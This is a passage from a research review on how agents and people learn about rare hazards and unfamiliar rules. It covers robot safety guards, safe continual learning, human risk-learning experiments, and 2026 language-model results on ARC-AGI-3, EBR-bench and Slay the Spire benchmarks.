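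Three robot control models each ran 40 trials per condition in simulation. Every model had learned its task only from safe demonstrations.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous scenes in which the robot caused the accident | 84.2% (101 of 120) | 24.2% (29 of 120) |
| Safe scenes in which it finished the task without an accident | 63.3% (76 of 120) | 55.8% (67 of 120) |

The first rate, from hazardous scenes, does not count whether the robot finished its task, so a guard that made the robot freeze would get a perfect score. The second, from scenes without hazards, shows how much the guard interferes when nothing is wrong. The loss of 7.5 percentage points is only nine trials and could be chance, although all three robots did slightly worse with the guard.

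The fall in accidents is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence comes from only two hazards, and the door works the same way as some hazards in the guard's training. The guard also misses hazards often, given that a single accident ends the run. If a robot with this guard met five such hazards, each with an independent 24.2% chance of destroying it, it would survive all five only about 25% of the time.

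### Learning a new task without forgetting old dangers

Training an agent to handle a new danger can erase what it knew about an old one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far training can move the network's weights.

The designer lists every state of the old task where some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. The method looks for a range around each weight such that every network within those ranges picks a safe action in every listed state. To certify this, it calculates a lower limit on the total probability that any such network gives to the safe actions. If m actions are safe, a total above m/(m + 1) is enough. For example, with two safe actions and a total above 2/3, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe ones together have less than 1/3, so the most likely action is safe. During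 training on the new task, the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge of that range.

The test used Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agents learned a new task with the holes in different places, then went back to the old task.

| Training on the new task | Old task: safe choice in dangerous states | Old task: episodes without a fall | New task: success |
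|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted training, the agent remained safe in most of the dangerous states, but it fell in nine out of ten episodes because one wrong choice on its usual route is enough to cause a fall. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt again kept every choice safe and scored as well on the new task as unrestricted training. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old task, with a modest drop in new-task performance on the eight-by-eight grid.

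The guarantee covers only the old task, and only if the agent always takes its most likely action. The agent still has to learn about the new holes by falling into them in training. The designer also needs a complete list of dangerous states, which is easy to make for a small grid but infeasible for NetHack. The method therefore preserves what an agent has learned about a hazard after someone has identified it.

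### What counted as new

| Experiment | New in the test | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Positions of lava, walls and goal | Lava and its effect |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, pictures | The kind of picture | An action with a constant reward |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, driving | Obstacles on the road | Obstacles in the ditch |
| Singh and colleagues | One undisclosed change to the computer | The kind of task, and often the software feature involved |
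| Liu and colleagues | Two hazards | Other hazards, some of which work in the same way as one of the two |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Positions of holes or apples | Every unsafe action in the old task |

None of these tests contains a danger completely unlike anything the agent knew. Lava in a new place is a known hazard in a new arrangement. The obstacle on the road is close to a rare kind of hazard, because the agent has learned what obstacles do but has never met one on a road. AGNI's changes come nearest to an unknown rule, since the agent's expectation is wrong. Even so, a language model has probably read about text encodings and file permissions, and has to work out which known cause is responsible.

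### What caution costs

Caution reduced performance only slightly when it was selective. The agent that asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures still labelled nearly all digits correctly. But with more than 100 training grids, agents that used Kenton and colleagues' classifier alone solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

Whether a loss like the robot guard's is acceptable depends on how common and how harmful the hazards are. The guard prevents an accident in 60% of hazardous scenes and loses 7.5% of tasks in safe ones. If one scene in ten is hazardous, the guard is worth using if an accident is at least slightly worse than one failed task. If one scene in 1,000 is hazardous, an accident has to be as bad as about 125 failed tasks, so the guard would be worth using to prevent an injury but not a broken cup. These estimates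 leave out any tasks the robot completes or fails in hazardous scenes, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

Caution can also raise the score when agents earn points by surviving. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) compared methods for adapting to an unfamiliar version of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All the agents had an accident in nearly every round of practice, but the risk-averse ones had theirs later, scored higher from the first round, and kept their lead through ten rounds.

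An agent playing alone can't ask for help, so it needs a substitute, such as stepping back. Asking for help was easy to learn in the picture experiment because it always earned the same reward, but the substitute often won't. Retreating from a monster, for example, is safe in an open room but fatal in a dead end.

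## Studies of people: learning from few and rare events

A person who sees spikes in an unfamiliar video game will usually avoid them the first time, because spikes are dangerous elsewhere. Experiments have tested how much people depend on such knowledge, and how well they judge rare events from their own experience alone.

### A game without familiar meanings

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, takes a key and leaves through a door. Touching a pink enemy, landing on spikes or falling below the lowest platform restarts the game. The researchers told players to finish quickly but did not tell them the goal. They also made versions that looked different but kept the same structure and shortest path, and recruited 120 different people for each version.

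| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, key and door drawn as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
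| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects, only 42 of 120 players did. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting and that similar-looking things behave alike, matter more than knowing what a key or a spike is. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks because each change was made on top of the earlier ones. Hiding the meaning of objects added 2.5 minutes, and hiding the objects among decoys added another 3.4. Disguising platforms and ladders added 2.9 minutes, and making each one look different added another 2.9.

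In the last version, many people gave up even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Players died about twice a minute, as in the original, but had twelve times as many deaths in total, mainly because the game took eleven times as long.

An artificial agent was also tested to check whether the altered games were simply harder to see. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 without them. A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million either way. Of the visual cues tested on the agent, only similarity mattered. Hiding it nearly doubled the number of steps, probably because the agent's type of network treats similar-looking parts of an image alike.

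Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Agents that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Learning the rules from a few contacts

People can learn quickly even when objects have no familiar meaning. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), 300 people played simple games from a set of 90. Every object was a single-coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player. People usually learned a game within a few minutes and used what they had learned on levels with new layouts. They typically touched deadly objects only a few times in all their attempts at a game, while DDQN, a standard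 reinforcement learning agent, touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

To explain the difference, Tsividis and colleagues built EMPA, a program that learns a game by working out its rules. The rules cover how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. EMPA starts with all of them equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it plays.

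Suppose the player touches a red block and dies. EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect and that all objects of one kind behave alike, so it rules out every candidate in which red blocks are harmless. After this single death, it treats every red block as deadly, including those on levels it has not seen, and plans its route around them.

The same assumptions would sometimes mislead a NetHack player, since an ordinary can of grease protects the hero but a cursed one makes the weapon slip. Tsividis and colleagues note that people can still learn when such assumptions fail, and suggest extending EMPA to do the same.

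EMPA's learning efficiency, a measure that combines levels won with steps taken, was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of them. But EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it searches among rules written in the same language as the games. The experiment is good evidence that the right prior knowledge makes very fast learning possible, but it provides little evidence about how an agent could acquire that knowledge or do without it.

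EMPA's way of exploring would also be dangerous in a game with permanent death. It deliberately touches each new kind of object, and people in the experiment did much the same. In NetHack, a hero who did this would soon touch a cockatrice, which is fatal with bare hands.

### Told the odds, or left to sample them

One encounter is enough to learn the outcome only if it is always the same. When outcomes depend on chance, people have to estimate how often each occurs, and they often give rare ones too little weight.

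In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so each percentage comes from 25 people. When a gamble does not pay or lose the stated amount, the result is zero.

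| Better gamble on average | Alternative | Chose better gamble, told the odds | Chose better gamble, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

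The third problem most closely resembles a rare hazard. In it, 36% of the students who knew the odds risked losing 32 points, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. In all six problems, the two groups differed in the direction expected if samplers gave the rare outcome less weight, though the difference in the second problem could be chance.

Giving rare outcomes little weight isn't always a mistake. In the first problem, the rare outcome is getting nothing, which has a 20% chance. It deterred most students who knew the odds from choosing the better gamble, but most samplers chose it.

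### How much small samples explain

The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. If an outcome has a 10% chance of appearing on each click, a student who clicks that button seven times has about a 48% chance of never seeing it (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478).

Even people who click more often tend to see too few rare outcomes. If 1,000 people each click 20 times on a button that gives a rare outcome 10% of the time, the expected average is two rare outcomes per person. About 392 people will see fewer than two, 285 exactly two and 323 more than two. The average is still correct because the people who see too many make up for those who see too few.

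This imbalance grows as the event becomes rarer. If the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of people who click 20 times never see it. The other 2% see it at least once, so they observe a frequency of at least 5%, which is at least fifty times the true rate. So most people will be too bold and a few will be far too cautious, even if everyone remembers and counts perfectly.

The students' choices depended strongly on what they saw. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the risk. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took the risk.

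Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling explains almost the whole effect. They reanalysed the students' choices using the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose when they know the odds, in which people give rare outcomes extra weight. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates were close to the frequencies in their samples, with a median error of six percentage points. The students had the odds wrong because their samples were unrepresentative, rather than because they misjudged what they had seen.

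Later evidence supports most of this argument but suggests that sampling error explains less of the difference than it claims. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they took a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Sampling error was the largest cause of the difference between people who read the odds and people who sampled. But in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, an average difference of 14.8 percentage points remained. In trials where the frequencies people saw were close to the true odds, Wulff and colleagues still found a difference in five of the six problems with enough data.

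Another possible cause is that people give recent outcomes more weight. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. A rare event is seldom recent, so this weighting would reduce its influence even in a large sample. However, only ten of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed on this point found such an effect.

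### The hot-stove effect

People in these experiments could keep sampling a gamble after a bad result, but outside the laboratory they often stop. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Someone who overrates an option tries it again and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it avoids it and never gets the evidence that would correct them.

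Suppose eating a new kind of fruit gains 3 points half the time and loses 1 point the other half. It gains 1 point on average, so it is worth eating. Each learner tries it once and tries it again only if the first result was good. The learner estimates the fruit's value as the average of the results it has seen.

| First try | Second try | Share of learners | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | None | 1/2 | −1 |
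| 3 | −1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 3 |

The average estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 0.5, half the true value. Half the learners will permanently avoid a useful food. If everyone had to try the fruit twice, the average estimate would be 1 and only a quarter of learners would think it harmful.

Learners can underestimate an option even if they don't avoid it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and once more if it is not. The ten extra results dilute a first average of 1 to an expected 2/12, or about 0.17, while the single extra result dilutes a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative for 58.7% of learners. Denrell proves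 that if better early results always lead to more sampling, the average of all results is too low for any distribution of outcomes.

A Bayesian learner, which takes its sample size into account, avoids the bias on average. But Denrell shows that when both the results and the learner's prior are normally distributed, most such learners still end up with estimates that are too low, while a minority end up with estimates high enough to balance them.

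People also seem to learn more from bad experiences in games where they choose what to try. Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had players find out which objects in a computer game gave good or bad results. Players learned the bad objects better than the good ones, and generalised more strongly from the bad ones to new objects. A player who mistakes a good object for a bad one avoids it, so the mistake lasts.

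Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory weakens the bias against risky and new options, but also makes the learner more likely to stay with bad ones. Whether a learner should avoid an option after one bad result depends on how much chance was involved. Avoiding red blocks after one death is correct if touching them always kills, but avoiding a fruit after one bad result is a mistake if it is harmful only half the time.

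### From people to artificial agents

The calculations about small samples apply to any learner, and the hot-stove effect applies to any agent that chooses what to try based on earlier results. But designers have remedies that people often lack. In a simulator, they can have an agent retry an option that turned out badly as many times as they like, and they can let many copies of the agent pool their experience.

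The speed at which people learn a new game is much harder to carry over. The players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment had known about ladders, keys and falling since childhood, so unlike a network with random starting weights, they were not learning from nothing. For the same reason, human baselines in game benchmarks measure prior knowledge as well as speed of learning. Even with that knowledge, players of the original game died 3.3 times on average before finishing it, which permanent death would not have allowed.

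A language model has read about many hazards without meeting them. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, point out that people can learn from descriptions about unlikely events and even about things nobody will ever experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen a case, while a parent can read the figure in a minute. But the experiments on people do not show how much weight a language model will give to a rare danger it has read about.

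The experiments also differ from a game with permanent death because a bad result never removed anyone from the sample. In the fruit example, half the learners became too cautious after losing a point. If the bad result had been fatal, only a quarter of the learners would be left after two rounds of eating the fruit, and all of them would think it was worth 3 points.

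## Benchmarks: language models practising unfamiliar games

A language model usually plays with fixed weights, so it has to learn in context, from the text and images it receives before each move. Researchers have tested how well models do this using puzzle games that come without instructions, an obscure board game, and a card game with randomized runs. The best scores on all of them rose steeply during 2026.

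### Learning without changing the weights

Suppose a language model playing an unfamiliar game steps on a blue square and lands back at the start. The simplest way for it to learn from this is to keep the whole history in its input, so that it can see the move and its result each time it chooses its next move. But the input has a maximum length, and a long game fills it.

The model can also write a note, such as "blue squares send me back", which the harness adds to later inputs. Notes take little space, but they contain only what the model believed at the time. If a hidden timer rather than the colour caused the jump, the note will mislead the model until it writes a better one.

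Another option is to store the full record outside the input and let the model search it. A search for "blue" would find the event even thousands of moves later. But the model has to initiate the search, and a bad search term has the same effect as a bad cue in the episodic memory that Ritter and colleagues tested.

Finally, the model can write a program that predicts the next screen, with rules such as "if the next square is blue, move the player to the start". The agent can check the program against every move it has made so far. If the player stepped on a blue square twenty moves ago and nothing happened, the prediction is wrong and the model has to revise the rule. Once the program matches all the past moves, the agent can use it to test plans, since mistakes there do no harm.

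Most harnesses combine these methods. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and rewrite its own instructions while it plays. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent that tests its guesses about a game with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The rejected guesses are worth saving because the harness periodically clears the model's input, and the model might otherwise test the same wrong idea again.

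### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a collection of hand-designed puzzle games. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It isn't given a list of objects, the rules or the goal, and it gets no reward for partial progress. Each game has several levels, so what the agent learns on the first can help on the next.

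The agent starts each game without knowing its rules, which makes these games a purer case of facing unknown rules than most of the earlier experiments. But it can test the rules as often as it likes, and the designers use only basic concepts that people bring to any game.

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent gets full marks for finishing in 20 or fewer and loses marks if it needs more. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Aimless exploring lowers the score, but a reckless experiment lowers it no more than a careful one that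 takes the same number of actions.

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games for practice and compares models on a semi-private set, which developers cannot inspect. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same official harness on both sets, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A commenter in the forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* quotes the benchmark's technical paper as calling the public set "materially easier". Developers can also adjust a harness to the public games, since they can play them whenever they want.

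The table gives ARC Prize's own results in per cent. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
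| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The rise from 7.78% to 62.7% took about two months. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points. When each company's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points. Much of the 20-point gap therefore seems to come from how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning.

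ARC Prize also published GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings, and they fit this explanation. With the standard harness, the model's score rose from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because it finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. A model that forgets its reasoning has to work out the game again before each move, so more thinking time would help it more than it would help a model that can build on its earlier reasoning.

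Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so by September these games were no longer evidence that people learn faster than the best model. Scores in the contest for small systems without internet access were further from the maximum. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. These two scores come from separate leaderboards and are not directly comparable with each other or with those in the table.

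### What retained reasoning contributes

OpenAI read records of GPT-5.6 Sol's games to investigate the poor July results. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but none of the plans or conclusions behind them. The harness also started deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

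If each cell of the grid takes one character, a screen takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so this memory holds roughly 42 screens at most. An agent that receives one screen per move would have lost any event from fifty moves earlier, unless it had written a note. If that event was its only encounter with a hazard, it would have no example left.

OpenAI kept the reasoning in the input and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness.

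The weights and the games were the same in both conditions, so the gain of 25 points must come from what the model could carry from one move to the next. OpenAI changed both settings at once for the final score, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also tested only its own model, with settings it had used in training, so another company's model might gain more or less.

### Rules written as a program

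The Schema harness, from Zeng and colleagues, makes the model write the game's rules as a program. The model first decides which coloured cells form objects and which of their properties to track. Then it writes code for how each action changes the objects, tests the code against the record of play, and uses it to plan. When a prediction is wrong, the model revises the code and the plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games show how far the same model's score can move.

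| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|
| Official, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Part of the last step, from 38% to 95%, comes from a rule for second attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran each game at a high reasoning setting, repeated any game that scored below 80 at the maximum setting, and kept the better score. If an agent scores 100 on half its attempts at a game and 60 on the other half, it averages 80. With a second attempt after each 60, it gets 100 three times out of four and averages 90. The rule can't explain the whole increase, but it makes the scores hard to compare exactly. A second version of Schema, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated the weak games with Claude Fable 5, scored 98.98%.

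Writing a program may not be necessary for such scores. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a harness that saves each move and its result in a log file. Its developers cite research in which a model that retrieved only the relevant parts of such a log scored about as well as Schema, and used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that companies use to price a model's work) than Schema and a similar harness. Faisal reports that the winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, describes a system that likewise gives the model a complete history to search with code.

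The Duck, an early contest winner also from Tufa Labs, keeps its instructions and the recent history and drops the oldest messages. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made results worse and credited better base models and the ability to read images. GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, without a harness like Schema requiring it to.

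So stronger models seem to need less help forming a theory of the game. They still need the history to base it on, since Astra lost 37 points when the harness discarded its reasoning.

A tested program also addresses a failure from the meta-learning experiments, where a world model kept predicting that an agent would walk through a new kind of gate. In Schema, the first failed attempt to pass the gate would contradict the program and lead to a correction. But the program is tested only against what the agent has already done, so it can fit every past move and still mispredict what happens when the agent first steps onto a lethal square.

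### A board game played ten times

Models can do well at puzzle games by quickly grasping simple rules. The research group Epoch AI wanted to know whether models also improve with practice at a long, complicated game, so it chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game in which the player explores a wilderness. The game is played mostly through cards, so weak vision or spatial reasoning matters little.

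Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times, with a rulebook, a card lookup tool and a folder for notes. The model has to discover and achieve 21 objectives. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. In the notation of the meta-learning objective, K is 8 and H is 10, so the model has eight unscored playthroughs in which to take risks.

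Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert player had achieved. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

### Why practice didn't help at first

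GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 struggled partly because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were harming them. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The two models lost 2.1 cards per round to damage and got 7.7 rounds a day. An expert loses about 0.6 and gets about 15 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and gets 5.3.

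The models also explored too little. The player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI counts 32 broad types of deck. Each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its learning playthroughs, depending on the model, although trying a bad deck there carried no penalty.

Epoch AI learned more about why the models' play failed to improve by giving them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, so failing to discover the right lessons was probably not the models' only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models could follow explicit instructions but had difficulty turning general advice into good moves.

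An experiment with other games had similar results. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, summarises work by Yingying Guo and colleagues, who had 32 students play 709 games of three competitive types. With practice, most students moved from taking the largest immediate gain towards planning ahead. Measures of behaviour specific to each game improved for 29 of the 32. Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made mostly small, short-lived gains. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents reflected on their games but did not turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

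Generality Labs, which audited EBR-bench for Epoch AI in July, thought the set-up held the models back. It found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. It suggested more playthroughs, warnings before compaction and regular reminders to reorganise the notes. Epoch AI had tried code tools and other harnesses without significant gains, and it regards keeping good notes without reminders as part of the ability it wants to measure.

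The length at which compaction starts affects scores a good deal. When Epoch AI lowered it, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points (about 2.8 objectives) and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9 (about 2.5 objectives).

Epoch AI suggested in July that models remain limited by what they were trained on, and that companies had not made games like this a priority. This is plausible but hard to test from outside, because the companies don't publish their training data.

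### When models began to improve

A model may do well in its last playthroughs because it practised or because it was good to begin with. To separate the two, Epoch AI also gives each model a run of only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is the result of the ten-playthrough run minus the result of the two-playthrough run. A model that achieves 12 objectives in the longer run and 9 in the shorter one has a learning score of 3. Each result is the better of two scored playthroughs, so picking the better one does not by itself create a gain.

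In July these learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models were gaining between two and three. Ou later reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou may have excluded Opus 5.5 because its large gain came in only one setting.

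The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out. Because a person can play a game for the first time only once, Epoch AI measured people's improvement as the better score from their last two playthroughs minus the better score from their first two. The players knew that the early playthroughs did not count, and may have given up points to explore. That would inflate their gains, though Epoch AI found no sign of it in the records of play.

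Later models learned through the same kind of notes, so the harness probably had not prevented learning altogether. Epoch AI did change the instructions in August to make clearer that the model must find the objectives itself, but it has also observed that more capable models write better notes. It is still unknown whether they gained this ability from training on similar games or from more general progress.

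A high score can also have little to do with gradual improvement. According to *Benjamin Ou*, a page of report summaries from Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra achieved all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players skip much of the travel and damage control that the benchmark is meant to test. Recognising the card's power was a real discovery, which earlier models had missed even though they used the card. But a player who relies on it learns little about surviving without it.

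EBR-bench changes the order of the cards between attempts but keeps the map and objectives the same, so a model can reuse knowledge of places as well as rules. Gains on this benchmark are good evidence of few-shot adaptation, but weaker evidence that a model could adapt to worlds whose layout changes after every attempt.

### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark has models play *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. The game randomly generates the route, enemies and rewards of each run. The player builds a deck of cards along the way and has to preserve health through a long series of battles, and a lost fight can end the run for good.

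Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the leading models now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting, where they could barely win some months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give more detail in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Share of runs won | Original game | *Slay the Spire 2* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, easiest setting | 98% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, hardest setting | 17% | 35% |
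| GPT-6.1 Sol, hardest setting | 20% | – |
| Top human players, hardest setting (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

Astra's 98% could come partly from memorised strategy, since people have written about the game for nearly a decade, but not from memorised routes, because no two runs are alike. Epoch AI added the sequel, released in 2026, to test whether prior knowledge explained the score. Astra won more often there, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, as the human results also suggest. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original do not come only from prior knowledge. That seems right, though knowledge of the first game probably helps with the second. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also won a single randomly generated daily challenge in the sequel, which came out after the period covered by the model's training data.

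SpireClimb measures how well a model plays a new run, but not whether the model would play its tenth run better than its first.

### Testing one kind of memory at a time

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used *Slay the Spire 2* to find out which kinds of stored knowledge help. Its harness builds a new input for each decision and never includes the full history. The input has five parts: general instructions, the legal actions for the current type of situation, the relevant game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and strategic guides. The harness includes a guide only when its trigger, such as a type of fight, applies.

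They chose not to search old logs for similar moments, because two states that look alike can require opposite play if the order of the cards or the player's items differ.

The main experiment had five conditions with ten games each at the easiest setting. The agent won three games without the stored summaries and guides, and six with the guides. The 95% confidence intervals for these win rates are 10.8% to 60.3% and 31.3% to 83.2%, respectively. If the guides made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they help. An experiment would need roughly 40 to 50 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 30% and 60%.

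Adding summaries of earlier runs to the guides made no visible difference, with six wins in ten games either way. But ten games per condition could easily be too few to reveal a helpful or harmful effect.

Even a clear benefit from the guides would not have shown that the agent learned from play, because people had written one of the sets and the stores stayed frozen during these games. A set that the system produced by filling in templates also gave six wins. There is therefore no sign that human authorship mattered, but the sample is again too small to rule out an effect.

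The system can also write guides from its own mistakes. It looks for fights where the agent lost more health than usual against the same enemy, tests whether a proposed guide improves the decision, and rejects or merges most proposals. This caution makes sense because the game is random, so good decisions often lead to bad results.

In a separate series of games, the stores did change between runs. The agent moved to a harder level after each win, tried again after each loss, and got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8 out of 10. This kind of progress is hard to interpret, because an agent that never learns but has a 0.2 probability of winning each run would still climb one level every five runs on average.

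### Separating practice from prior knowledge

The clearest way to measure learning during play is to run the same model twice on the same tasks, once with access to its earlier experience and once without. *Continual Learning Bench* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this with sequences of tasks in areas such as software engineering. If one model scores 15 with its history and 14 without, and another scores 9 and 4, the second has learned more even though the first plays better. On this benchmark, models that kept their history in the input gained more than models with dedicated memory products.

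| Test | What differs between the runs compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Whether experience carries over between tasks | Learning from earlier tasks |
| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs or two | Learning from eight more playthroughs |
| ARC-AGI-3, as OpenAI tested it | Retained reasoning and compaction, or neither | The value of memory within a game |
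| *Slay the Spire 2*, as Cheng and colleagues tested it | Which stores the agent can use | The value of stored text, whoever wrote it |
| SpireClimb | The model | Skill on new runs, from any source |

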